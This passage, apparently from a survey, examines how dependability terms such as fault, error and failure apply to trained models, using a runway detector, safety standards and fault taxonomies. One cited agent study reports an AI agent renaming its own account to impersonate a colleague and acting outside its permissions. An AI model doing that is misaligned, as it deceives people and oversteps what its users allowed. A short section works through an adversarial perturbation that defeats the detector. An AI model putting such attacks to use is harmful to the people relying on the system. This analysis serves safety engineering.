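*VEDLIoT* (2022), a paper about deep learning in connected devices, makes much the same claim. The argument is that nobody can guarantee that a deep network will perform as intended, because its behaviour depends on the training and validation data. But a lack of guarantees does not make something random. Nobody can guarantee that a large conventional program is free of mistakes either, and the standards still treat those mistakes as systematic.

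The white paper's argument also depends on a change of word. ISO 26262 refers to random hardware *failures*, and a footnote explains that the workgroup replaced "failure" with "error" for consistency. After that change, a broken circuit, a noisy measurement and a wrong prediction can all be "random errors". They are random in different ways:

| Source of randomness | What varies | Effect on a frozen network |
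|---|---|---|
| Physical failure | When a part breaks or a bit flips | The same image may give a different output |
| Measurement noise | The values a sensor records from the same scene | Each new image may give a different output |
| Statistical variance | The model that training produces | None, because training is over |

ISO 26262's category of random hardware failures covers the first row. These failures can affect a computer whether it runs a neural network or ordinary software, and the hardware requirements already deal with them.

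Measurement noise can make a detector's behaviour look random. If the camera records slightly different values from one moment to the next, the score of the runway's box might move between 0.49 and 0.51, and the box would flicker on and off. The heating controller would also switch on and off if a noisy sensor kept reporting temperatures just above and just below its target. Noise in the training data differs because its effect on the parameters is fixed once training ends.

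Variance is the source most specific to machine learning, and the white paper uses it to support its claim. Suppose developers train three detectors, each on a different sample of images. For the same new image, the detectors put the middle of the runway at 98, 101 and 107 pixels, and the right answer is 100. Their average is 102, so the bias is 2. The variance is the average squared distance from 102, which is (16 + 1 + 25)/3 = 14. The average squared prediction error is (4 + 1 + 49)/3 = 18, which is the squared bias (4) plus the variance (14).

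The developers then install the third detector, which outputs 107 whenever it receives that image. The variance described how the three detectors differed, but the other two are never used in flight. The white paper covers only models that finish learning before they enter service, so under its definition the installed detector's wrong output is systematic.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, reaches the same view of frozen models. Pai works at NASA's Ames Research Center and still assigns such a model a probability of failure, but derives it from the inputs:

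Pr(wrong output) = the sum of Pr(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this equals the risk. The runway detector's 0.029 is therefore the chance that it gets the next image wrong. The same formula works for conventional software. The heating controller's averaging routine is deterministic, but it is wrong exactly as often as a sensor is missing.

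Braband and Schäbe (2020), of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, make a more careful case for randomness in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that learned parameters come from a sample of data, so both the parameters and the decisions based on them are random. They conclude that the failures of a safety-related AI system should count against the budget for dangerous random failures.

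Their own example suggests that the randomness comes from overlap in the measurements. A program sorts objects into "left" and "right" by comparing one measurement with a threshold. Suppose measurements of left objects follow a bell curve centred on 0, those of right objects follow one centred on 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 2, the program puts about 2.3 per cent of each kind in the wrong group. It makes these mistakes because the curves overlap, not because of anything it learned, since somebody gave it the exact curves.

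If the program instead has to learn the curves from a small sample, it might put the threshold at 2.3. It would then misplace about 1.1 per cent of left objects and 4.5 per cent of right ones. Nobody could have predicted exactly how learning would change the rates, but an object that measures 2.1 now goes to the left every time. Braband and Schäbe are right that engineers need to allow for uncertainty about the rates, for example with confidence bounds, but it doesn't follow that the program's decisions are random.

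The distinction affects what engineers should build, since a second frozen copy would miss the same runways as the first. Running one copy twice on the same image would catch many flipped bits but would not recover a missed runway, though running it on a different image might.

### What remains of the argument

The workgroup's conclusion can hold without the claim about randomness. Programmers normally correct any fault they know could cause a dangerous failure, but the developers of a trained model know from their tests that it will give some wrong outputs, and they accept the model if there are few enough. Software standards don't clearly provide for accepting a model on this basis. As *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains, the numerical targets in safety standards apply only to random hardware faults, and all software faults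 count as systematic.

Delseny and colleagues recommend including a model's acceptable error rate in the system's specification, as engineers do for hardware components. That seems sensible whether the wrong outputs are random or systematic.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* is more optimistic about the existing rules. It accepts that some faults are specific to machine learning, such as those in a network's layout or training set. But it argues that these faults can only raise the component's error rate, and that most failures of conventional software also consist of incorrect outputs for some inputs. It concludes that ISO 26262's recommendations for failure analysis still apply. This is convincing for the equipment that receives the outputs, which has to cope with a missing box whatever the cause, but it does not help to decide how many missing boxes are acceptable.

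Several of the white paper's contributors later took up that problem in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues, 2022), which examined one example from railways and one from the car industry. In both, the models' performance was far from what the safety objectives required. The paper then assessed ways to lower the error rate, such as combining different models or letting a model decline to answer. Comparing an error rate with a target is enough to show such a shortfall, whether or not the errors are random.

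### The missed runway

The original runway detector discarded a good box because its score of 0.42 was below the threshold of 0.5, and the aircraft lost its automatic guidance. Engineers would describe the missing box differently in each vocabulary.

The table covers the case where the low score came from something in the trained parameters and no hardware was broken. Each row uses the terms of its own vocabulary. The road-vehicle standards do not cover aircraft, so their rows apply the definitions by analogy.

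| Vocabulary | Flaw in the model | Wrong internal state: a score of 0.42 | Wrong output: no box | Effect on the aircraft: lost guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laprie | Fault | Error | Failure of the detector, and a fault for the guidance system | Failure of the landing system |
| Civil aviation | **No agreed word**; error if somebody made a mistake | **No agreed word**; fault if it results from an error | Fault or failure | Failure condition |
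| IEC electrical vocabulary | Fault, if it makes the detector unable to perform as required | **No agreed word**; error if a correct score exists | **No agreed word**; the entries conflict on whether software can fail | Failure of the landing system |
| IEC 61508 | **No agreed word**; fault if the condition is abnormal | **No agreed word**; error if a correct score exists | Failure | Failure of the landing system |
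| ISO 26262 | **No agreed word**; fault if the condition is abnormal | **No agreed word**; error if a correct score exists | Failure, if a fault caused it | Hazard, if it could cause harm |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Functional insufficiency | **No agreed word** | Output insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour |
| Software engineering (1990 note) | Fault | Error, if a correct score exists | Failure | **No agreed word** |
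| Machine learning | **No agreed word** | **No agreed word** | Prediction error, or false negative | **No agreed word** |

The missing box is a failure of the model because the detector should have delivered one. It is also a fault for the guidance system, because it makes that system's position calculation go wrong, and a prediction error for the developers, because a labelled copy of the image would show a runway where the detector found none.

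One of these labels can change while the others stay the same. If the guidance system could navigate by satellite for a few seconds, it would still have a fault to handle but would not fail. The detector would still have failed, and the prediction error would be the same.

Whether a wrong output counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the detector's boundary. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies Laprie's chain to a larger system that includes both the trained model and the software that checks its outputs. A wrong output from the model is then only an error inside that system. A safety-related failure occurs if the checks do not compensate for the error well enough and it can lead to an unsafe action.

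In Pai's example of such a check, an aircraft's emergency braking system uses a network to look for No Entry signs at airports. Other software examines the network's results for 12 images and confirms a sign if the network found it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in three of the images, it has failed three times in Laprie's terms, but the component as a whole still delivers the right answer. If the network misses it in seven, the component fails too.

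The same example shows why civil aviation has no settled word for the flaw. Engineers normally leave mistakes in conventional software out of a numerical fault tree. Pai did so too, but included the network's failure to detect a sign and gave it a probability, noting that this departed from normal practice. Pai called the event a "malfunction", which is a kind of failure in aviation, and attributed it to "insufficient performance", which is neither a broken part nor a development error.

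Machine learning has the most gaps in the table. Approximation, estimation and optimisation errors may suggest where a problem came from, but they are averages over many images and do not identify what went wrong with this one. Some researchers fill the gaps with Laprie's words. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts an AI service's semantically incorrect text as a failure and calls the root cause a fault. Its definitions include nothing between fault and failure, so they provide no word for the score of 0.42.

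The score is also hard to name because nobody specified what score the runway's box should have had. In the heating controller, the 15 was wrong because the average should have been 20. Laprie's school can still call 0.42 an error because it led to a failure. But the same score would have caused no failure if the threshold had been 0.4, so an investigator could reasonably blame the threshold instead of the parameters.

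## Can a system fail while meeting its specification?

Before investigators look for the cause of the missing box, they have to decide whether the detector failed. They can compare what it did with what its makers intended or with its written specification. The specification usually matches the intention, but it is sometimes wrong.

### The case for judging by function

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail while meeting its specification, because they judge a service against the system's function. They say a service can fail either because it departs from the specification or because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". In the second case the fault is in the specification. Somebody may have left out a requirement, misunderstood one, made an unjustified assumption or mistyped a number.

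Suppose the heating controller's specification had required the division by four. If a system failed only when it departed from its specification, the controller would not have failed when the boiler heated a warm room, and nobody would have a reason to correct the specification.

Avižienis and colleagues expect the specification engineers work from to contain faults, "as does any system". One of their examples is the failed American air traffic control project, whose first specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, a hundred times as long, although the controllers' needs had presumably not changed that much.

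A system can also breach its specification and still do its job. If a typing mistake in the specification sets the target temperature at 91 degrees and the programmer uses 19, the controller does what its makers intended. The 2004 paper is slightly inconsistent here. It lists non-compliance with the specification as one way to fail, but it defines failure by the system's function, not by the description of that function, so the controller's service is probably correct.

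The drawback of this measure is that people have to establish what the makers intended. They may recognise a failure only from its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". If the detector misses a runway at dusk and no document records what was intended, the airline and the manufacturer could sincerely disagree about whether it was meant to work at dusk.

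### The case for judging by specification

A written specification settles many such disputes in advance. If it requires the detector to work until half an hour after sunset, the airline and the manufacturer only have to look up the time of sunset. A buyer can reject equipment that does not comply, and two testers who have never met the designers should reach the same verdict. After an accident, the manufacturer can't change its account of what it intended. Even Laprie's school usually tests whether an output is right by checking it against the specification.

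Some recent work also defines failure in terms of the specification. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) credits the dependability community with the view that a failure is a deviation of the service "from its specification", which the 2004 paper rejected.

Khlaaf chose a definition of this kind for AI. The paper appeared on arXiv in June 2026, but its title page is dated March 2023 and names the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf took the definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, where a failure is the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform "within specified limits". Khlaaf's reasons were that fields use these words inconsistently, that people who borrow methods from safety engineering can misapply them if they change the terms, and that loose use of safety terms can mislead customers about how safe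 a product is.

One could object that a bad specification escapes blame. Khlaaf would reply that safety engineers look for harm, which a system can cause while meeting its specification. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car must move into the appropriate lane for its next turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. With only the first requirement, the car could cut in front of a lorry and this would not count as a failure.

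Khlaaf criticises AI developers who treat a system as safe because it does what they intended. The same criticism applies to using Laprie's measure to judge safety, since a system can perform its intended function perfectly and still harm people its makers never considered. A hazard analysis is therefore needed whether the system is judged against its specification or its intended function.

The specification is the better standard for judging failure in tests and contracts, where people need the same answer every time. An investigator has to be able to conclude that the specification itself is wrong, so in an investigation it is better to judge failure against the system's function.

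### Whose intention counts in aviation

Under the FAA's definition, a component has failed when it no longer functions "as intended". The definition does not identify whose intention counts or where to find it, but the rest of the circular gives some clues. Equipment has to work throughout the normal operating envelope in the aircraft's flight manual, and in the outside conditions that the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet. Manufacturers also have to check that their requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. A requirement can therefore be wrong, so the intention must be something more than the written requirements.

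Aviation's development standard, by contrast, suggests that a system cannot fail while meeting its specification. Delseny and colleagues quote its 2010 version, ARP4754A, in which a specification is a collection of requirements that together "constitute the criteria that define the functions" of a system. If the requirements define the function, equipment that meets them can hardly depart from it.

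Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives a clearer answer. Holloway works at NASA, and the document explains the results of a working group that grew out of an FAA workshop. It is not official guidance. The group replaced "as intended" with two terms:

- **Desired behaviour** is what the stakeholders need, including anything that the safety assessment or the regulations demand.
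- **Defined intended behaviour** is the written record of those needs.

A product has the property of "Intent" if the record is correct and complete with respect to the needs. It has "Correctness" if it matches the record under foreseeable operating conditions. The heating controller that divides by four as specified has Correctness but lacks Intent. A third property, "Innocuity", requires that any parts not required by the record do no unacceptable harm. In a later paper, *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway explain that the group avoided the words "requirements" and "specifications" because readers tend to ignore a definition when they already have their own meaning for a word.

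This scheme gives the regulator two separate things to check, and an engineer can say which one went wrong without first agreeing on what "failure" means. It assumes that the stakeholders know enough to express what they want. Under the group's rules, a manufacturer only has to state that assumption, not justify it. That is reasonable for a flap system but harder to accept for image recognition.

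### Specifying a task by example

Delseny and colleagues use the example of a car that has to detect pedestrians to illustrate the difficulty. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but then "person" needs a definition, and the dictionary definition is "human". Each definition uses another word that needs defining, and none of them describes a pattern of pixels.

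The workgroup concluded that examples may be the only way to specify some tasks. It therefore treats the training data as part of the specification, so the data must be correct, complete and consistent, like any other requirement.

But examples give the right answer only for the images they contain. Many different models fit the same training images but give different outputs for a new one. When the detector processes an image of a new runway, no document gives the right answer for that image. Someone has to look at it and decide that it shows a runway, and that person is judging by the detector's intended function.

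The examples can also contradict the written description. Bougacha and colleagues trained a second detector on runways inside their written limits and in the band just outside them. It found 7,808 of the 8,178 test runways in the band, which was correct according to its training examples but wrong according to the written limits. On the strict test, which counts these detections as false alarms, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the detector trained only on runways inside the limits.

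One way to avoid such conflicts is to write the description first and check the examples against it. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, did this for runway detection. They translated the operating limits of the landing system into properties of images, and those properties into requirements that engineers can verify in a dataset. This gives the written description priority, so an example that contradicts it counts as a mistake in the data. The method works for distances and angles, but less well for defining what a runway is. *RBT4DNN* (2025), on testing neural networks against requirements, identifies image inputs as an obstacle to writing formal requirements at all.

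Another approach is to specify how wrong an output may be. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes "perception contracts" for this purpose. Let x be the aircraft's true position, e the surroundings, such as the light, and h(x, e) the network's estimate of the position. The contract M gives a set of permitted estimates for each true position, and the network conforms if

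h(x, e) ∈ M(x)

for every position and surrounding that the contract covers. For instance, when the aircraft is 2 metres left of the centreline, the contract might permit any estimate between 1 and 3 metres left. If engineers can prove that the aircraft stays on a safe path whichever permitted estimate it receives, they have a precise test for a bad output. Researchers have built such contracts for automated landing.

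A contract of this kind derives the specification from what the aircraft needs, which brings it much closer to the system's function. But researchers build these contracts from data, so a contract that fits the network's estimates on familiar runways may not hold for an unfamiliar one.

The gap between the two measures depends on the task. Daw and Holloway list a collision-avoidance network that imitates a validated table of decisions. The table contains the right answers, so testers can compare the network with it directly. They also list a network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. Its assessors could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because of doubts about how representative the data were.

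### Wrong labels

Suppose the people labelling the runway detector's training images mistake pale concrete runways for taxiways and mark those images as containing no runway. The detector learns not to detect these runways, so it returns no box when the aircraft approaches one.

The detector has failed to perform its function and has breached a written requirement to draw a box around the runway. But if the examples are the specification, the detector has met it exactly. It would also pass its test if the same people labelled the test images, because each missed concrete runway would count as a correct answer.

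Delseny and colleagues could reply that the labels are a faulty part of the specification. That seems right, but calling the labels wrong requires a reference outside the examples. In practice, someone who knows what a runway is must be able to overrule the labels.

Label mistakes can come from source data as well as from careless people. Bougacha and colleagues found that the positions in a public database of runway corners were usually a few metres out, and sometimes more after an airport had repainted its markings. They corrected the positions separately for each source of images before using them to generate labels automatically. Otherwise the same mistake could have affected both the training and test labels.

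### A runway type nobody specified

Most large runways have a row of white stripes at the start. Bougacha and colleagues explicitly limited their detector's task to runways with these stripes. If such a detector misses a runway without them, it has not failed by either measure, provided that the limit reflects what its makers intended. An airline that relies on it to detect those runways is using it outside its function.

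Suppose the specification never mentions markings, but every runway in the training images happens to have stripes. The airline flies to an airport with an unmarked runway, and the detector misses it. If the makers meant the detector to work at the airline's ordinary destinations, it has failed to perform its function, and the specification should have covered markings. The car industry would call this omission a functional insufficiency.

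The written specification doesn't settle whether the detector met its requirement. The airline can argue that an unmarked runway is still a runway, so the detector breached the requirement. The manufacturer can reply that the examples showed what "runway" meant. The main advantage of a written reference was that it would prevent such arguments.

An omission from a specification is not always a fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible AI catastrophes, points out that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available to the system. If no aircraft with this detector ever flies to an unmarked runway, omitting markings from the specification does no harm.

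The gap can be large. The first version of the runway dataset covered only airports with a single runway, whereas 80 per cent of commercial air traffic uses airports with two or more. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses that dataset and defines its detector's task so that the aircraft is on the approach path of exactly one runway. That limit is sensible for research, but an airline that adopted the definition unchanged could find that it excluded some approaches to parallel runways.

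### A detector that is accurate enough

In the last case, the labels are right and the runway is an ordinary one. The specification requires the detector to find at least 97 per cent of the runways in a test. It finds 9,800 out of 10,000, or 98 per cent, and enters service. It then misses the runway in front of the aircraft.

If the 97 per cent figure is the whole specification, the detector has not breached it. No single miss could breach it on its own, because the test allowed 300 misses. A 301st would have broken the requirement, though it would have been no worse than the first. An investigator would have to report that the aircraft lost its guidance although every component met its specification.

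Laprie's school avoids this result by using two specifications. The functional specification describes correct service, which here is a box around the runway. The dependability specification sets how often and how severely the service may fail. The missed runway is therefore a failure, but the detector remains acceptable as long as such failures are rare enough. On this reading, the 97 per cent figure allows up to 3 per cent of outputs to be wrong, but each wrong output still counts as a failure. This is the better reading for the engineers who design the guidance system, because they have to deal with every missing box, including those the specification allows.

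An overall percentage can also be a bad requirement. The 200 misses in the test might be all 200 images of one airport. Every aircraft landing there would probably lose its guidance, but the detector would still meet its specification. The fault would be partly in the specification, which should have set a minimum percentage for each airport. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) recommends that requirements for learned components also cover uncertainty, confidence thresholds and safety boundaries. For the runway detector, this would mean justifying the threshold of 0.5 that removed a good box.

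### Systems with no single function

The function of a general-purpose AI model is much harder to state than that of a runway detector, because the model writes programs, summarises documents and answers legal questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines reliability as a system's ability to perform its "intended function" consistently. One of its examples of unreliability is a model that cites a non-existent precedent in a legal brief. The report asks evaluators to specify which uses are intended and which are not.

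Even a list of uses may not settle whether a system has failed. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that "use case" is ambiguous, because people can describe the same system's use as broadly as "social media" or as narrowly as "next-token prediction" (predicting the next piece of text). A model that invents a precedent has failed as a legal assistant, but it may have done well at next-token prediction, since the invented case could be a very plausible continuation.

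Khlaaf argues that the risks of a general model are "intractable" to evaluate without a defined operating domain, because the model has too many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, describing the application, the people involved, the interfaces and the assets at stake. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. If Khlaaf is right, it makes more sense to count the failures of a legal research product than those of the model inside it.

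Researchers studying AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, often narrow the question further, to a single task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses Laprie's three terms but defines a failure as a violation of the service specification. Its task specification consists of a goal, conditions that must hold throughout, permitted actions and a budget.

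In one of their examples, an agent has to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends the question to somebody else and spends 81 turns waiting for a reply. It misses the goal and acts outside its permissions, so the written parts of the specification are enough to call this a failure.

Wang and colleagues also have a category for faults in the task description, where the description was defective from the start and the agent could not have known. To use it, an annotator needs some idea of what the user wanted beyond what the user wrote. The annotator therefore has to consider the function, even though the definition of failure mentions only the specification.

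Judgement is hard to remove from other rules as well. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes instructions for a model that reviews records of agents at work. An agent's omission can count as a failure if the user explicitly requested the missing action, but not trying another approach counts only if the record shows that the approach was available and "reasonably called for". The first rule is fairly easy to check against the record, but two careful reviewers could disagree about the second.

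Other researchers define failure without referring to the function or the specification. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) studies agents that call outside software tools, and defines a tool's failure as a deviation from what the client expects. If the client expects an answer within two seconds and receives it after ten, the tool has failed, even if nobody promised an answer in two. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) defines failure modes by the harm or risk they bring to people. Its list includes "unanticipated use", in which a developer does not foresee a plausible use of the system. In that case the developer has failed, but the system may have worked as its makers intended.

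## What counts as the fault in a trained model?

Once investigators agree that the runway detector failed, they have to find out why. In the heating controller, they would find a line of code that divides by four and correct it. The detector has no line that describes a runway, because a training program set the millions of parameters that determine which runways it finds. The investigators could therefore blame that program, its data, the design of the network, the parameters, the image, or whoever decided to rely on the detector at that airport.

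Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues pointed out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) that a badly chosen training setting or unrepresentative training examples may make a network go wrong even when the code that builds it has no bugs.

### Six candidates

In Laprie's terms, several of these causes can be faults at once, because they belong to the same chain. Suppose again that people labelled pale concrete runways as taxiways. The wrong labels are a fault in the training process. They cause the training program to calculate wrong corrections to the parameters, and these corrections are errors. The training process fails when it delivers parameters that give concrete runways low scores. Those parameters are a dormant fault in the detector. An image of a concrete runway activates this fault and produces a low score, which is an error. The detector fails when it outputs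 no box.

| Candidate | Example | What activates it | Error | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program rescales the labels by mistake | A training run | Wrong corrections to the parameters | Correcting the code and retraining |
| Data and labels | Concrete runways have the label "taxiway" | Training on those images | Corrections that lower the scores of concrete runways | Correcting the labels and retraining |
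| Model and objective | The loss penalises a missed runway too lightly | Training with that loss | Parameter values that suppress doubtful boxes | Changing the loss and retraining |
| Learned parameters | The parameters give concrete runways low scores | An image of a concrete runway | A score of 0.42 | New parameters |
| Unusual input | Snow covers half the runway | The image is itself the activation pattern | A low score | Nothing, if the image is accurate |
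| Decision to use the model | An airline relies on the detector outside its limits | An approach to an unsuitable runway | No position estimate in the guidance system | Restricting the routes or adding a sensor |

Training code is the closest to ordinary software. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) describes a programmer whose network recognised only 10 per cent of handwritten digits, no better than guessing. The likely cause was a typing mistake that rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting it raised the accuracy to 95 per cent. The fault was in one line, but correcting that line would not by itself have repaired parameters already learned from the wrong labels.

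Wrong labels also have a location, since someone can find the images and relabel them. Laprie's school counts omissions as faults, so a shortage of hazy images can be the fault, but an engineer can't point to it in the data because every image there may be correct.

Some design choices are as easy to locate as a wrong line of code. In another case that Jahangirova and colleagues describe, a network predicted zero whenever the right answer was negative, because its last layer used ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. Other choices are only worse than an alternative. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues that the team had expected a model to need at least four layers in each half, but they ended up with about half as many, and the smaller model worked better. If that makes the larger model faulty, almost any model becomes faulty once somebody finds a better design.

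*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes parameters, which a model learns from data, from hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, which people or their tools set. A wrong hyperparameter is usually easier to identify than a wrong parameter, because a model has far fewer hyperparameters. A learned parameter is hard to call wrong on its own, because its effect depends on all the others and nobody specified its value. But if a particle flips a bit in a stored parameter, engineers can compare the parameter with a backup copy and restore it.

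An unusual image is a fault only if something went wrong before it reached the detector. If the camera's lens is cracked, the camera's failure is an external fault for the detector. But if the image accurately shows a snowy runway that the makers intended the detector to find, it only activates a fault inside the detector. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if engineers can reproduce its activation. A frozen detector's fault is solid, since the same image produces the same miss every time. But nobody can easily describe the full set of images that activate it, whereas a missing sensor is all that activates the heating controller's fault.

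The decision to use a model may be a fault even if the model does everything its makers intended. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), a study of software built on language models, classifies this as a "model bug". One of its examples is asking a chat model to generate an image. The developer needs to choose a different model, because the chat model has no flaw that retraining should correct.

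### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model go wrong, often so slightly that a person would not notice. A simplified detector shows how this can work. It takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and calculates the runway's score by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

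Suppose half the weights are 0.005, the other half are −0.005, and a runway scores 0.93. An attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00005, but together they lower it by 0.5, to 0.43, so the detector discards the box. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.005, because most of them would cancel out.

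Laprie's school would call the altered image a malicious external fault, or an attack. It could do harm only because the detector had a vulnerability, which is an internal fault. This distinction is useful because the two faults have different remedies. A security team can protect the connection between the camera and the detector, and the developers can make the score less sensitive to small changes. Making the score less sensitive would be worthwhile even without an attacker, since dirt on the lens might occasionally have a similar effect.

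The idea of a vulnerability fits less well. In a conventional attack, the vulnerability might be a missing check on the length of incoming data, which a programmer can add. In the simplified detector, no single weight is the vulnerability. Each contributes one ten-thousandth of the effect, and the detector needs the same weights to find runways. The vulnerability is more like missing shielding against physical interference. The detector as a whole lacks protection, which engineers might add from outside, for instance by comparing its result with another sensor's.

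The reasoning can also become circular. Avižienis and colleagues write in one place that an external fault needs a vulnerability to cause an error, and in another that it "usually" does. Under the stricter rule, every successful attack proves that the detector had a vulnerability, but the developers learn nothing from this about what to change. The term "vulnerability" becomes informative when somebody finds a change that would have stopped the attack.

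### Is "fault" still a useful word?

Laprie's "adjudged or hypothesized cause" doesn't need a location. An omission in a specification has no line number, yet engineers call it a fault. An analyst can therefore name the lack of hazy images, or the decision to train without them, as the fault in the detector, so that the people who collect the images know what to do. Avižienis and colleagues also accept that several faults often contribute to one failure, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between the data and the design.

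The opposing view is that "fault" is a useful term because engineers can diagnose a fault, isolate it, remove it and check that it has gone. *The landscape of software failure cause models* defines a software fault as a minimal set of deviations from correct code, so every deviation in the set must be necessary for the error. "Not enough training data" does not meet this standard. It could explain almost any missed runway, and engineers cannot remove it without training a new model, which may behave differently on any input.

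Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this second view in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*. They tested four tools that try to identify what is wrong with a deep-learning program, on both real and artificial faults. When they accepted only the known repair as the right answer, the best tool found on average 31 per cent of what it should have found (a recall of 0.31).

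The researchers then searched for other repairs. They altered the settings and structure of each faulty model step by step, trained every version ten times, and kept those that were on average at least as accurate as the known repair. When they also counted these alternatives as correct, the best recall rose to 0.61, because the tools had often pointed to a change that worked as well as the known one. If several unrelated changes fix the same problem, it is hard to say which one identifies the fault.

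Ordinary programs can also be repaired in several ways, as the heating controller can. But a programmer can usually predict from the code what a correction will do, whereas a network's developers have to retrain it to find out. Naming a fault in a network is therefore more of a hypothesis, but Laprie's definition allows for hypotheses, and developers can test this kind. When Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector on additional runways from just outside the original limits, it found most of the runways that their first detector had missed. The gap in the original data was clearly a cause of most of those misses. Calling the data faulty is reasonable if the analyst also says what change to the data should prevent the failure.

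### Counting faults in deep-learning programs

Humbatova and colleagues built their 2019 taxonomy from developers' accounts. They read 1,059 discussions and code changes from Stack Overflow and GitHub, and found 149 that concerned problems specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 examples. The taxonomy sorts the 375 examples into 92 types under five headings: the model, its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to software libraries. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, at least half had encountered 13 of the 15 categories.

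Interviewees mentioned a lack of training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times, but the online material contained one example of wrong labels and none of too little data. Incorrect use of a library appeared ten times online and never in the interviews. Developers can ask strangers online why a program crashes, but can't get their missing images that way. A count that uses only online material will therefore probably understate faults in the data.

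Researchers still use the taxonomy. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts faults into the taxonomy's categories and counts a composite fault once for each defect it contains.

That counting rule makes a large difference. In a paper last revised in October 2026, Jahangirova and colleagues examined five collections of supposedly real deep-learning faults and judged 305 of the 490 cases suitable for analysis. Those 305 cases contained 547 separate defects, including 13 in one case. The most common types were a wrong activation function (the function a layer applies to its results), with 76 examples, and incorrect data preparation, with 69.

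Many of the cases also differed from the developers' original reports. The researchers checked whether the faulty code, the repair and the training data matched the report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 of the 305 cases (15.4 per cent) passed every check. In one of the others, the people who compiled the collection took a list of right answers from the report, arranged it in eight columns and trained the network on that instead of the original data.

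Jahangirova and colleagues say that a deep-learning fault occurs when a component's behaviour is inadequate for its task because of a human error in development or training. They take the idea of inadequate behaviour from the first version of ISO 21448, the car standard for harm that occurs when nothing is broken. So they use "fault" for what car engineers call a functional insufficiency, but only when human error caused it. Laprie's school would call the inadequate behaviour the failure and the result of the human error the fault.

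### Counting faults in agents

Three studies from 2026 cover AI agents. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) analysed 409 corrected bugs in five frameworks (libraries for building agents). General programming mistakes caused 52 per cent of the bugs. Another 22 per cent had causes specific to agents, such as sending a model a request in a format it did not accept.

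Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 reports and code changes from 40 projects and analysed a sample of 385. The largest group, 155 faults, concerned infrastructure such as software installation. In a survey, 145 developers rated the relevance of the fault types at an average of 3.97 out of 5. The published counts do not quite match, since the fault groups total 370 and the symptoms 352. The 22.7 per cent reported for "data and validation errors" is a share of the 352 symptoms.

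Islam and colleagues annotated 1,268 posts and pieces of code. Logic bugs were the most common type, at 22.6 per cent on Stack Overflow and 30.2 per cent on GitHub. Model bugs made up 5.9 per cent on Stack Overflow and 2.3 per cent on GitHub.

The studies use the three words in different ways:

| Study | What it counts | "Fault" | "Error" and "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humbatova and colleagues (taxonomy) | 375 examples from documents and interviews | The root cause of a problem in building a deep-learning system | Everyday senses |
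| Jahangirova and colleagues | 305 cases with 547 defects | Inadequate behaviour that results from a human error | Everyday senses |
| Zhang and colleagues | 409 corrected bugs in frameworks | A static defect in code or configuration | A failure is incorrect behaviour visible from outside; "error" has its everyday sense |
| Shah and colleagues | 385 reports and code changes | The problem that a report or code change concerns | "Error" appears in the names of ten of the 12 symptoms; faults show up as failures |
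| Islam and colleagues | 1,268 posts and pieces of code | "Bug", with a type and a root cause | "Effect" takes the place of failure |

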